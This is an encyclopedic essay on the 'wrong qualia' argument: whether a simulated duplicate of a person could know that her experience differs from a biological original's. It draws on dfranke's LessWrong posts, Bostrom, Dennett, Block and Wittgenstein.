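# The "wrong qualia" argument: could an inhabitant of a simulated world know that its experience differs from a biological one?

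## The simulated world and the argument about its inhabitants

The "wrong qualia" argument, in epistemology and the philosophy of mind, concerns whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could ever discover that their experience differs from biological experience. In this scenario, a computer runs a whole world, including its people, in such detail that they behave and speak exactly as biological people would. Their experiences still differ from ours because silicon, rather than living cells, produces them.

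The argument appears mostly in forum discussions about whether we live in a simulation, but it draws on a long philosophical discussion of minds with swapped or missing colours. *We are not living in a simulation*, a post by the pseudonymous writer dfranke on the discussion forum LessWrong from no later than August 2013, contains a full version. dfranke presents the argument as an objection and tries to answer it, and commenters dispute the answer. People who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that nobody can know whether their own experience is the ordinary kind, and others conclude that silicon could never have made experience different.

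### Qualia, functional organisation and substrate

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Definitions tend to stop at examples like these. One commenter under dfranke's post explained this by saying that minds are finite, so their descriptions run out. People might say they recognise a car by its windows, and windows by their glass, but eventually they can say only that a thing looks the way it looks. The commenter expected any perceiving machine to reach the same limit, and doubted that "qualia" refers to anything more mysterious. Someone who doubts that qualia exist at all can reject the argument at this point, because it depends on them.

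Everyone else needs a way to say what a brain and a computer might have in common. The usual candidate is functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. For example, an AND gate has two inputs and an output that is on only when both inputs are on. In a follow-up post, *Three consistent positions for computationalists*, dfranke mentions making one out of a transistor, a neuron or rocks in a desert. All three gates have the same functional organisation, though they have almost nothing else in common.

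A functional isomorph of a system is a second system with the same fine-grained functional organisation, in the corresponding state. Two systems that match only coarsely can both answer "red" when somebody holds up a tomato, yet differ in nearly everything that happens between the question and the answer. An isomorph of a person has to match her down to the level at which her brain works, which may be the neuron or something smaller. But dfranke points out in the follow-up that if every elementary physical event counts as part of the organisation, then any change of material changes the organisation, and nothing made of silicon could be an isomorph of a brain. So the argument needs a level of detail coarse enough for silicon to match and fine enough to determine everything the person says and does.

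Substrate dependence is the view that a system's material, and not only its functional organisation, affects what it experiences. This is a fairly modest view, because someone who holds it can accept that silicon minds exist and have rich experiences, and need only deny that the same organisation guarantees the same experience. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the opposite principle, organisational invariance, which holds that systems with the same functional organisation always have the same experiences. In *All of dfranke's Comments + Replies*, dfranke describes the opponents' thesis as the claim that the machinery's side effects make no difference to consciousness, and that all that matters is whether the computation is the same.

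Much of the forum discussion goes back to one use of that thesis. In *The Simulation Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) claimed that there was a significant probability that his readers were living in a computer simulation. His reasoning requires that a conscious person could run on a computer. The premise, which *We are not living in a simulation* quotes in full, is that "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". (One thing supervenes on another when the first cannot vary unless the second does.) Bostrom assumes this, while admitting that it is "not entirely uncontroversial", but he needs only a weak version, in which copying the brain's computational processes down to the level of individual synapses would generate subjective experience. On this view, neurotransmitters and other small chemicals affect experience only through their influence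 on the computation.

Taken strictly, the weak version implies only that a simulated person would have experiences, not that they would be the same as ours, though the remark about chemicals suggests they would be. dfranke attacks a different hypothesis, that any perfect simulator of a conscious being has the same qualia as that being. By dfranke's definition, a perfect simulator can correctly answer any question about the state of the simulated system, down to the smallest physical scale. For this reason dfranke considers the hypothesis much weaker than anything Bostrom proposes. It is weaker in that it covers only perfectly detailed simulations, but it is stronger about qualia, because it requires them to be the same, while Bostrom's minimum requires only some experience. A simulated person with the wrong qualia would satisfy Bostrom's minimum but refute the hypothesis dfranke attacks.

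### Mara and Mara-S

Mara is a biological woman looking at a ripe tomato. Light from its skin reaches her retinas, signals travel through her visual cortex, and she judges that the tomato is red and ready to eat. If you ask her about the colour, she will say it is vivid and closer to orange than to green, and that tomatoes looked just like this when she was a child.

Mara-S is Mara's functional isomorph in a simulated world. A computer holds a record for each part of Mara's brain that matters to how it works, and a program updates the records so that they affect one another as the matching parts of her brain do. The tomato in front of Mara-S and the light coming off it are part of the same simulation. When a simulated friend asks her about the colour, she gives Mara's answers word for word, including the one about her childhood.

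Mara-S differs from the people in *The Matrix*, the film in which machines keep human brains in tanks and feed them a false world. Bostrom calls the film's scenario ridiculous and considers a computer simulation more plausible. Mara-S fits the definition of a simulation scenario that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, in which a computer program that simulates an ordinary subject and her surroundings generates the subject's experiences. A person in a tank has a biological brain, so we have no special reason to doubt that red looks to her as it looks to Mara, only that the tomato she sees exists. With Mara-S, we can doubt that red looks the same to her, even if we grant that a simulated tomato is a real tomato. dfranke makes the same distinction, accepting that a brain in a vat with artificial inputs is possible in principle but rejecting a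 Mara-S with human qualia.

If substrate dependence is true, Mara-S's experience might differ from Mara's in several ways. Mara-S might have inverted qualia, which are experiences of familiar kinds, swapped with one another so that the similarities among them are preserved. The tomato would then look to her as grass looks to Mara. Because all the colours are swapped together, orange things would still look more like tomatoes to her than grass does, and she would have called the tomato's look "red" ever since she learned the word. Or she might have alien qualia, which are experiences of kinds that no biological person has, with the same similarities among them. The tomato would then have a look that Mara could neither name nor imagine, but orange and pink things would look as similar to it as they do for Mara.

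The other two possibilities are faded and absent qualia. Faded qualia are weaker or less varied than the subject judges them to be. Mara-S would see something close to a dull pinkish grey and sincerely call it vivid. With absent qualia, she would have no experience at all, even though her eyes track the tomato and she talks about its colour with apparent interest.

These possibilities differ in how much Mara-S gets wrong. In the inverted and alien cases it is hard to find a mistake. She believes that the tomato looks the way tomatoes have always looked to her, and it does. Her experience differs from Mara's, but she has made no claim about Mara. In the faded case she believes that her experience is vivid when it is not, so she is wrong about her own current state of mind. If she has no qualia, either her mistake is larger or she has no beliefs about experience in the full sense, only states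 that produce the right sentences. An argument that she does not know whether her qualia are inverted may therefore establish much less than an argument that she does not know whether they have faded.

### The argument in steps

With Mara and Mara-S in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A simulation can copy a person's functional organisation.
2. What a person experiences depends partly on her substrate.
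3. Functional organisation fixes what a person says and judges.
4. So Mara-S judges her experience exactly as Mara judges hers.
5. So nothing internal to Mara-S reveals the difference.

The claim about copying is partly a matter for engineers, but it also raises a conceptual worry. The computer that runs Mara-S may have only a handful of processors working through a list of instructions, with no wiring that resembles a brain. Her "neurons" are entries in memory that affect one another only through the program. Someone could hold that these entries describe Mara's causal organisation without having it, much as a timetable describes trains. That person rejects step 1 and need not consider the later steps. If a copy this good is possible, the next question is a practical one about what sign its inhabitants could have, in their physics or in the history of their world, that they are living in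 a simulation.

Step 2, substrate dependence, is by itself a little too weak to support the argument. It states that some changes of material change experience, but leaves open whether the change from cells to silicon is one of them. The argument requires the stronger claim that Mara-S's experience does differ from Mara's. One way to test this claim is to suppose that surgeons replaced Mara's neurons with chips one at a time. Her experience would have to change somewhere along the way, and the question is whether she could fail to notice. Whether the difference would make Mara-S's experience wrong is a separate question about values, and answering it requires a further standard.

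What a person says follows from her functional organisation almost by definition, since speech is one of its outputs. Step 3 also covers what she judges, which is a harder case. On one account, to judge that the tomato looks vivid is to be ready to say so, reason from it and act on it, so Mara and Mara-S make the same judgement. On another account, a belief about what one's own experience is like (a phenomenal belief) can include the experience itself. When Mara thinks "it looks like *this*", her experience of red may be part of the thought, as a sample glued to a page is part of a catalogue. Mara-S would then have a different belief that she puts in the same words. So the claim that Mara-S judges "exactly as Mara does" depends on what a simulated person's beliefs about experience refer to.

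The move from step 4 to step 5 depends on the rarely stated assumption that nothing inside Mara-S could reveal the difference except by changing what she judges. This may be right, since it would be odd for something to reveal the difference while leaving all her thoughts and sentences unchanged. But a defender of self-knowledge can reply that Mara can base her judgment on the red itself, which Mara-S lacks even though she would defend her opinion with the same words. The argument therefore faces the old epistemological problem of whether a person can know something when her duplicate would be just as confident but mistaken. The inverted and alien cases also stipulate that all relations of likeness stay in place, and it is not obvious that every range of experience is symmetrical enough to allow such a swap.

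### Two conclusions

If the steps hold, the sceptical conclusion soon follows. Mara-S's confidence that she is having an ordinary experience of red does not show that she is, and Mara has the same confidence, produced by the same organisation. If Mara can rely only on her judgements, she cannot rule out that she is in Mara-S's position, and neither can we. So none of us can know that our qualia are the standard ones, those a biological person has in the same situation.

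A commenter under *Three consistent positions for computationalists* gave a mild version of the idea. If simulated people have different qualia from real ones, then "we know our simulated qualia and not the real ones and can't compare". This version is mild because the inhabitant still knows her own experience and lacks only the comparison. The commenter argued against dfranke that a difference no inhabitant can detect is no evidence that we are not inhabitants.

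The other conclusion comes from reading the argument as a reductio, a proof that an assumption is false because something unacceptable follows from it. Mara knows what her experience is like, since she is looking at the tomato and few things are plainer to her than how it looks. If step 2 were true, the remaining steps would imply that she does not know this. So step 2 is false, and experience does not depend on substrate.

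The sceptic and the defender of the reductio agree that if substrate dependence is true, people lack a certain kind of knowledge of their experience. The sceptic accepts substrate dependence and concludes that people lack this knowledge, while the defender holds that people have it and rejects substrate dependence. The reductio has two weak points. It singles out step 2 for rejection, when the same discomfort would equally justify rejecting step 3 or the move from 4 to 5. It also requires that the argument threaten knowledge we plainly have, and the inverted and alien cases do not obviously meet that requirement. Most people who have thought about it would say that Mara does not know whether tomatoes look to her as they look to other people, so an argument that took away only this knowledge would take away something she never clearly had. The reductio is much stronger when it starts from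 the faded and absent cases, where the argument threatens her knowledge that the tomato looks vivid, or that it looks like anything.

### The argument at work on LessWrong

dfranke belongs to neither party. *We are not living in a simulation* combines a firm belief in substrate dependence with an equally firm belief that people can tell they have the right qualia.

The case for substrate dependence begins with a simulated universe that contains only two large spheres orbiting each other. The equations have an exact solution, so an ordinary computer can answer any question about where the spheres are and how hard they pull, within the limits of its memory. Even if the simulated spheres are the size of Jupiter, the computer exerts no more gravity than it does when switched off. dfranke concludes that "reasoning about a physical phenomenon is not the same as causing a physical phenomenon". dfranke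 then argues in the post that qualia are physical phenomena, so a machine that works out what a person would feel does not necessarily feel it, and what the machine does feel, if anything, depends on its own physical form.

One design that dfranke thinks would work, if synaptic firing is the level that matters, makes the position vivid. A computer simulates a brain's synapses, and a cable runs from it to millions of tiny spark plugs in the physical arrangement of a human brain, which fire in the pattern that the program predicts. The array of plugs would have human-like qualia. The computer alone, working out which plugs ought to fire, would not. (dfranke suspects that real spark plugs would be too crude, and that the right level of detail lies somewhere between synapses and the smallest physical scale.)

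One commenter replied to the gravity comparison with an example from the computer game SimCity, where gravity holds the residents to the street and turning the real computer upside down does not send them into the sky. Each world's gravity acts within that world, so simulated gravity can be real for the simulated residents even though it does not pull on us. Another commenter compared qualia to a sonnet, which is the same poem whether it is written in pencil, ink or skywriter's smoke. A third observed that some processes are like gravity, while others are like multiplying 1234 by 5678, which any suitable machine can actually do and not merely depict. This commenter added that people on both sides were choosing analogies to suit what they already believed. The third reply seems the fairest, because the two spheres show that simulating a thing does not *always* produce it, but they do not settle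 whether experience is more like Jupiter's gravity or more like multiplication.

dfranke then considers an objection, and here the wrong-qualia argument enters. A critic might grant that silicon would not give a simulated person human qualia and still say that she would have qualia of some kind. Perhaps you are such a person. "You're experiencing qualia, but those qualia are all wrong" compared with what a creature of flesh ought to have. How would you know, when you have only your own life to go by?

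The post's answer is "I know my qualia are right because they make sense." On a scorching day, dfranke steps outside, feels hot, dislikes it, and goes back in, and can cite that feeling to explain why. With the qualia of a computer chip, dfranke would feel purple instead of hot, or would have some quale that no human language can describe. A person who felt purple would be unable to explain going back indoors, because they would have nothing against purple.

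In terms of the numbered steps, dfranke keeps substrate dependence and gives up the claim that functional organisation fixes judgement. On this view, a person with the wrong qualia would notice the mismatch and be baffled. But the example changes only one quale. The heat now feels purple, while the person's attitude to purple is still that of someone who has met it only in things like curtains and grapes. A commenter pointed this out straight away, saying that in the simulation you would object to purple and call it "hot". dfranke answered that a simulation in which people had one sort of qualia and behaved as though they had another would "go completely haywire". Another commenter could not see why, since someone who feels purple in the heat and moves to the shade to stop feeling it does exactly what someone avoiding heat does. A late arrival to the thread put the objection most neatly,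 writing "Purple makes sense" in the character of someone who had felt purple outdoors all their life.

dfranke does have something left to say here. Heat hurts, and the hurting may itself be a quale. If Mara-S flees the sun with no unpleasant feeling at all, then perhaps the sense really has gone out of her behaviour. But she will still report that the heat was unbearable, because Mara does. Her case has become one of faded qualia, and it offers her no more help in finding out.

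A longer comment made the same point using dfranke's own definition of a perfect simulator. The commenter imagined a being that works out the exact laws of our universe and its exact state an hour before dfranke wrote the post, then simulates the universe from that moment on a computer. The commenter asked when the two worlds would diverge. If the simulated dfranke writes the same post, with the same sentences about knowing one's qualia to be right, the commenter wanted to know what difference remained between the two dfrankes and why it could not affect what they did. If the simulated dfranke does not write the post, the commenter argued, then either no simulation can capture something about qualia, in which case they are not physical, contrary to what dfranke insists, or the simulator made a mistake and was not perfect.

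I think this settles the narrower dispute. A perfect simulator must, by definition, correctly predict what dfranke will say on coming in from the heat, including his explanation. A simulated dfranke therefore passes the test of being able to connect one's qualia to one's actions.

dfranke's other concessions in the thread point the same way. One commenter asked whether a simulation could sort its states into pleasant and unpleasant, and report that some simulated meat tasted like chicken. Yes, dfranke replied, a program could make those judgements without having any of the qualia. The commenter drew the natural inference: if the sorting and reporting can happen with or without qualia, then a person's success at them is no evidence that she has qualia, let alone the right ones. Asked elsewhere in the thread whether a simulator with no human brain inside it could reason just as we do, dfranke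 again said yes. Such a simulator could presumably reason its way to the sentence "my qualia are right because they make sense".

The spark plugs raise the same difficulty. They send nothing back to the computer, so the simulated person talks about her feelings the same way whether or not the array is plugged in. A commenter concluded that the qualia in the plugs are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on the simulation, and wondered how her descriptions of them could be accurate except by luck. dfranke answered that a program can predict what a spark would do without a spark, just as one can predict that a ball will fall without dropping it. This explains why the descriptions are accurate, but it also implies that the qualia played no part in producing them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that qualia "feed back on the rest of the world".

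Another commenter suggested that if life evolved inside a simulation, natural selection might produce beings whose qualia matched their purposes. But selection works on behaviour, so it could favour a feeling of heat over a feeling of purple only if the two led to different behaviour, and in a perfect copy they do not.

Near the end of the thread, dfranke granted that simulated qualia would feed back on a simulated world, but fell back on distinguishing them from the qualia "actually occurring", which belong to the hardware and would make no sense in the simulated world's terms. A commenter replied, "Proof?" The critic in the original objection and dfranke used different standards for whether qualia are right. The critic called them wrong when they differ from those a biological creature ought to have, while dfranke called them right when they fit a person's actions and surroundings. If the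 tomato looks to Mara-S the way grass looks to Mara, her experience is wrong by the critic's standard but right by dfranke's.

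## What would make an experience wrong and not just different

When dfranke and the critic disagreed about whether a person's qualia were right, they were comparing them with different things. An experience's reference standard is what we compare it with when we call it correct or wrong. Until someone specifies that standard, the argument shows at most that Mara-S's experience differs from Mara's, not that it is wrong. Two people's handwriting can differ without either person making a mistake. If two clocks differ, at least one is wrong, but only because both are supposed to show the same time.

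The philosopher John Locke imagined swapped colours in a 1689 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*. A violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men can tell the flowers apart and both call the violet blue, so Locke saw no falsehood in either man's ideas. Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* adopts a distinction that helps explain why. A colour experience feels a certain way, and it also represents objects as having certain colours. This representation can be accurate or inaccurate, as a statement can. If the feeling is something beyond this representation, it can't be inaccurate, because it doesn't represent anything.

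Anyone who calls Mara-S's qualia wrong has to say what those qualia ought to match, and why. The candidates are the biological original, the norm in her community, the things she perceives, her own earlier experience, and the role the experience plays in her life.

### The biological original

The critic in dfranke's post compares Mara-S with a biological creature. By that standard, her qualia are wrong if silicon changed them. She could not discover this by examining her experience, because she has no other experience to compare it with.

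A cable from Mara's brain would not settle the question either. In *Quining Qualia*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) imagined an apparatus that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. The receiver reports a yellow sky and red grass. A technician then turns the plug upside down, and the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass. The technicians could decide which way up the plug belongs only by making the two people's reports agree. But people with swapped colours give matching reports anyway, so agreement would not show that the plug was the right way up.

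It is also unclear why biology should set the standard. Biological people might set it because they came first, or because cells are special. To separate these reasons, suppose that the people of the base world, the one no computer runs, are made of silicon and developed without a designer. Much later, they use cells to grow a woman who is a functional isomorph of one of them. If the standard belongs to whoever came first, she has the wrong qualia, even though she is as biological as Mara. If it depends on cells, everyone else in that world has always had the wrong qualia, even before there was any biological experience for theirs to differ from, and it is hard to see what would make that true.

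Coming first does matter when someone sets out to make a copy. If engineers built Mara-S to reproduce Mara's experience, but tomatoes look to Mara-S the way grass looks to Mara, then the engineers have failed and Mara-S's experience is wrong in the way a misprint is wrong. The mistake is the engineers', not Mara-S's. If they wanted only to reproduce Mara's behaviour, or if Mara-S behaves like Mara by coincidence, then nobody has made a mistake.

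The biological standard looks even stranger when applied to a simulated city of a million people and one biological woman, whose brain is in a tank connected to the simulation. She grows up in the city and learns her colour words from her neighbours. By the biological standard, she sees tomatoes correctly and the million simulated people don't. They would still be wrong after she died, because they would still see tomatoes differently from how a biological person would. The standard is consistent, but it gives the simulated people no reason to care how she sees.

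Mara-S could make the same accusation against Mara. Each one's experience differs equally from the other's, so Mara-S would have as much right to call Mara's qualia wrong, compared with what a creature of silicon ought to have, as the critic has to call hers wrong. Only a history of copying would give a reason to treat Mara's experience as the standard, and even then the mismatch would only justify a complaint about the engineers.

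A remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein explains why choosing Mara as the standard gains her so little. In section 50 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he says that we can call the standard metre in Paris neither one metre long nor not one metre long. This is because of the bar's role in measuring, which another bar could have had, and not because of any extraordinary property. If Mara's experience defines the right look of red, then we don't describe her experience by calling it right. A realist can object that the bar has a definite length whatever its role, and that Mara's experience likewise has a definite character. That seems true, but an experience can have a definite character without being correct. The comparison also makes the critic's position look stronger than it is, because anyone can lay a rod against the bar in Paris, but nobody can compare an experience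 with Mara's in that way.

### The norm in the community

In the city of a million, most people would probably say that the woman in the tank was the odd one out. There are good precedents for letting the majority decide, and Dennett borrows one from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Phenol-thio-urea tastes very bitter to three-quarters of people and like water to the rest, and the difference is hereditary. If only the people who taste the bitterness had children, the substance would in a few generations be as bitter as anything in the world, and if only the others did, it would become tasteless, with no change in the substance itself. So whether a substance counts as bitter depends on who the normal tasters are.

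By this standard, Mara-S's experience is probably not wrong. Her neighbours run on the same computer, so if silicon changed her experience, it presumably changed theirs in the same way. Her experience departs from the norm only if her community includes people like Mara, whom she has never met.

She could check part of this. If a powder tastes of nothing to her and everyone else spits it out, she learns that she is unusual. But in that case her reaction differs from theirs, and the argument concerns differences that leave every reaction the same. Wittgenstein's beetle, in section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, best describes her position with those differences. Everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is by looking at their own. The boxes might all hold different things, or things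 that keep changing, and one might be empty. Wittgenstein argues that if these people still have a use for the word "beetle", it is not the name of the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

Wittgenstein's beetle example shows that a community can share the word "red" without red looking the same to all its members, so a common language is no evidence of a common norm that Mara-S's experience could meet or fail to meet. The example does not show that the boxes are empty. In section 272, Wittgenstein even allows that one section of mankind might have one sensation of red and another section another, though nobody could verify it.

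There may be no such norm among actual people. In a 1960s experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, 50 people picked out the light that looked purely green to them, with no hint of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, although a shift of 15 nanometres is enough to make a light look distinctly bluish or yellowish. The natural reading is that people who pass the usual tests of colour vision see the same light as slightly different greens, and nobody concludes that those far from the average see green wrongly.

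The community is therefore a good standard for public words such as "bitter" but a poor one for felt qualities. If the simulation's operators deleted most of Mara-S's neighbours and the survivors were those least like her, her experience would go from right to wrong by that standard without changing.

### The things perceived

A better reason for calling an experience wrong is that it misrepresents the world. If a white wall looks pink because of the sunset, the experience is inaccurate no matter how the wall looks to anyone else. Some philosophers, called representationalists, think that the character of an experience consists entirely in what it represents. On this view, having the quale typical of ripe tomatoes just is having an experience that represents something as red.

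On this view, a difference in qualia is always a difference in what the experience represents. If the tomato looks to Mara-S the way grass looks to Mara, then Mara-S's experience represents the red tomato as green, and she has misperceived every tomato she has ever seen. She could hardly find this out, because she already believes that tomatoes are red, and her friends' reports and instrument readings all confirm that belief.

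The Stanford Encyclopedia gives three reasons to think that someone who has had inverted colours since birth isn't misperceiving anything. First, she can use colour to find and sort things as well as anyone else, so it would be arbitrary to say that she misperceives colour and they don't. Second, red things have reliably caused a particular state in her all her life, which is plausibly enough for that state to represent red. Third, she learned the word "red" from other people, so she means what they mean when she says that strawberries look red, and it is not credible that she is always wrong about how things look to her.

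Each reason has an answer. The inverted person may differ functionally from other people, which would make it less arbitrary to say that her experience is the wrong one. Theories that explain representation by reliable causes have well-known problems. And perhaps people can be mistaken about what their experiences represent. The first answer does not apply to Mara-S, however, because she is Mara's functional isomorph, so it is harder to argue that her experience is wrong than that the ordinary inverted person's is.

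In *Inverted Earth* (1990), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the representationalist view by imagining a change to the world instead of the person. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour to the one it has here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. Colour words are inverted too, so people there use "blue" to mean yellow. Scientists fit your eyes with colour-inverting lenses, then take you there. The lenses cancel the change, so the sky looks just as it did at home, and when you call it blue, the locals agree.

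At first you are mistaken, because your word "blue" still means blue and your experience represents the yellow sky as blue. Block argues that after fifty years of living and talking with the locals, your word means what theirs does, and the state that yellow skies cause in you has come to represent yellow. This step depends on how words and concepts get their reference. The sky has felt the same to look at throughout. If all this is right, the character of an experience can stay the same while what it represents changes, so the character cannot consist in what the experience represents.

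The case bears on Mara-S even without representationalism. Your experience of the sky was inaccurate when you arrived and accurate fifty years later, though it felt the same. So accuracy depends on how the feeling is connected to the world, and almost any feeling could have been connected to yellow. Mara-S has had the right connection all her life, because red things cause the look that tomatoes have for her, whatever it is, and she uses that look to find them.

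Representationalists can reply in two ways. They can say that after fifty years the qualia have changed along with what they represent, so gradually that you never noticed. Or they can deny that the representation changes, perhaps because a state represents what evolution shaped it to track, and yours evolved on Earth to track blue. In that case you misperceive the sky for the rest of your life. Both replies have drawbacks, and Bartlett argues in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that the case is an even more serious problem for theories based on reliable causes than their critics suppose. If Mara-S's world has an evolutionary history of its own, the evolutionary reply implies that she does not misperceive, because her ancestors' eyes would have developed to track the colours of simulated fruit.

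On another view, Mara and Mara-S can represent a tomato's colour differently and both be accurate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, colour might be relative in the way that motion is. A tomato in a lunchbox on a train is stationary relative to the passenger and moving relative to someone on the platform, and neither of them misperceives it. Likewise, one tomato could be red for Mara and green for Mara-S. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker objected that if everyone's colour experiences were inverted overnight, grass would not become red. This is a serious difficulty for the relative view, but rejecting that view doesn't show that Mara-S's experience is wrong. It could simply be that the tomato is red and looks red to both women, but seeing it feels different to each.

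### One's own earlier experience

Mara and Mara-S both say that tomatoes looked just like this when they were children. A person's own past seems a fairer standard for judging their experience than a stranger's brain. Someone who woke up and found that grass looked red would say that something had gone wrong.

If Mara-S has lived in the simulation since birth, she meets this standard, because her tomatoes have always looked the way they look now. She might fail it if engineers scanned Mara's brain yesterday and started the copy this morning. She would then remember Mara's tomatoes, and today's might look different. But her memory has the same organisation as Mara's, so she judges, as Mara would, that today's tomato looks the same as the ones she remembers.

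In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers what such a comparison amounts to. He imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" each time he has a certain sensation. He cannot define "S" in words, so he defines it by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. This is supposed to ensure that he remembers the connection correctly in future, but he has no criterion for whether he has. Whatever seems right to him will be right, he says, and that means only that we cannot talk about "right" here.

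Appealing to a second memory does not help to check the first. In section 265 of the Philosophical Investigations, Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. We can sometimes overrule our memories of outside things, however. In his example in section 56, two chemicals combine to produce a colour, and if it looks brighter to you than it did yesterday, you may conclude that your memory is wrong. Mara-S can correct her memory of a tomato against a photograph, but she has nothing to check her memory of what it was like to see the tomato.

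The usual reply is that there can be a fact of the matter even if nobody can check it. Suppose a hermit hummed a tune on the last evening of his life and left no trace of it. Nobody will ever know which tune it was, and he may have misremembered it himself, but he still hummed a particular tune. In the same way, Mara-S's tomatoes either look as they did last year or they do not, whether or not she can tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* records that critics of Wittgenstein have long replied this way, denying that a claim must be correctable to be true.

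The reply works if the diary passage is about the unreliability of memory. The encyclopedia's entry, partly following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, rejects that reading. It holds that "S" never acquired a meaning, so the diarist has made no claim that a hidden fact could make true. If so, the hermit example doesn't help, because we know what it means for two tunes to be the same, but the diarist hasn't yet said what it means for two sensations to be the same. Every reading of the passage is controversial, and *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* concludes that the argument in section 258 cannot be cogent.

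Even on the stricter reading, Mara-S is in a better position than the diarist, because she learned "red", "looks" and "same" from other people and uses them to say that the tomato looks the same as before. The challenge does apply to a philosopher who points inward and declares that *this* is the right quale, with no public word to identify it.

### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett gave a version of the problem that does not need a private language. Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn are coffee tasters at Maxwell House, responsible for keeping the flavour constant from year to year. After six years Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys the coffee. He says it tastes the same as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and dislikes that taste. Sanborn has stopped enjoying it too, but he says that his preferences are the same and the taste has changed. He thinks something must have gone wrong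 with his taste buds, because he would still love the coffee if it tasted as it used to.

Either man could be mistaken. Chase's qualia may have changed so slowly that he didn't notice, while his preferences stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed, and he may be misremembering the old taste, like someone who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks tiny. Or each may have changed a little in both ways. Each man can confidently report only that he used to like the coffee and now does not, which would be true in all of these cases.

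Tests would help in extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee twice within a few minutes, his claim about six years looks weak. If a physiologist finds damage close to Sanborn's taste buds, his story gains support. But Dennett describes a case that he thinks no test could decide. Surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty. He gradually adapts, until he calls sugar sweet again and behaves exactly as he did before. Suppose we learn that the adaptation took place in the mechanism that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, and his memories have shifted so that he no longer notices. Or perhaps the comparison happens before the taste becomes conscious, and sugar tastes sweet again. Chase cannot tell which is true, and according to Dennett physiologists cannot either, because physiology does not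 show where along the nerves the qualia appear.

Dennett concludes that there are no qualia, if qualia are properties that their owner apprehends directly. He adds that people do not even know what they mean by "that taste". Chase first says the taste is the same, but when his wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience, he thinks it over and agrees.

A realist about qualia can accept most of this and still resist the conclusion. The tasters show that people cannot reliably distinguish a changed taste from a changed reaction to it by memory, but there may still be a difference between the two. Chase's change of mind about "that taste" may mean only that the phrase has two uses, one for the flavour and one for the flavour together with the enjoyment, and he can ask about each. In the case of the crossed taste buds, we might be able to work out which story is true from a good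 theory of which brain processes are conscious, even though we cannot do so from Chase's testimony.

The realist has to give up the idea that people have special authority over how their qualia have changed over the years. Dennett thinks this leaves the realist with little. He expects people to insist that they still know how it is with them *right now*, and he compares them to a man in the *Philosophical Investigations* who lays his hand on top of his head to prove that he knows how tall he is. The comparison is fair to someone who says only "it is like this". But Chase can also say that the coffee in his left hand tastes more bitter than the tea in his right. That claim could be false, it does not rest on six-year-old memories, and he is usually in a good position to make it. Mara-S can likewise say that the tomato looks more like an orange than like a leaf. She knows this even if the qualities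 of her experience are the reverse of Mara's.

Even a perfect memory of past experience would not settle whether a changed experience was wrong. A person who has a cataract removed sees brighter blues than before but does not conclude that her eyesight has got worse. *Inversion against intentionalism*, a handout for a philosophy course, discusses a man with inverting lenses who relearns his colour words, then forgets his earlier life and functions normally again. Grass now looks to him the way blood once did, yet anyone who thinks neither of Locke's two men is mistaken has the same reason to think this man isn't. One's past is a useful standard because sudden changes are often signs of injury, but in those cases the fault is the injury rather than the change in experience itself.

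### The role an experience plays

The remaining standard is close to dfranke's own, under which qualia are right when they make sense of what a person does. Suppose Mara and Mara-S each touch a hot pan. Both snatch their hands away, run for the cold tap and say it was agony. Mara is in agony, but Mara-S feels only a faint tingle.

If the only standard is an experience's functional role, Mara-S meets it automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a functionalist definition on which an experience has the quale of red if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the person uses it properly in thinking about red things and acting on them. Under a similar definition of pain, whatever Mara-S feels would fully count as pain, because a functional isomorph's states have matching causes and effects. To call the experience wrong, we must distinguish the hurting from the role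 and say that a state with that role ought to hurt.

An experience could arguably be wrong, and not just different, if it didn't fit the behaviour that goes with it. Agony gives a person a reason to pull her hand away, but a faint tingle doesn't give her a reason to scream. Colours seem to lack any comparable fit, since nothing about the look of red makes it the proper look for ripe fruit. That is why a pain that hardly hurts is harder to explain away than dfranke's purple heat.

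If Mara-S's judgements follow her organisation, she could not discover the misfit by reflection, because she would judge that she was in agony. Wittgenstein seems to leave no room for the misfit at all. In section 271 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he considers a person who keeps forgetting what "pain" means and applies the word to different things, yet always uses it in a way that fits the usual symptoms. He compares the supposed error to a wheel that turns without moving anything else, and says that such a wheel is not part of the mechanism. But in section 304 he also insists that no difference could be greater than the one between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it. Most people would agree if they had to choose between two operations that produced the same cries and later complaints but only one of which made them suffer, so suffering can matter a great deal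 even if it affects nothing else.

This standard has an advantage over the others because it depends on Mara-S's own life and would apply even if there were no Mara, no neighbours and no past to compare it with. But it gives an odd result. A burn that hardly hurts is good luck for Mara-S, and she would be worse off if someone corrected it. With pleasures she would lose out, because she would call a meal delicious while barely tasting it. In both cases, her clearest error is believing that her experience is stronger than it is. Mara-S cannot make the same accusation against Mara, as she could with the colours, because Mara really is in agony when she says she is.

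## What a simulated person's beliefs about experience refer to

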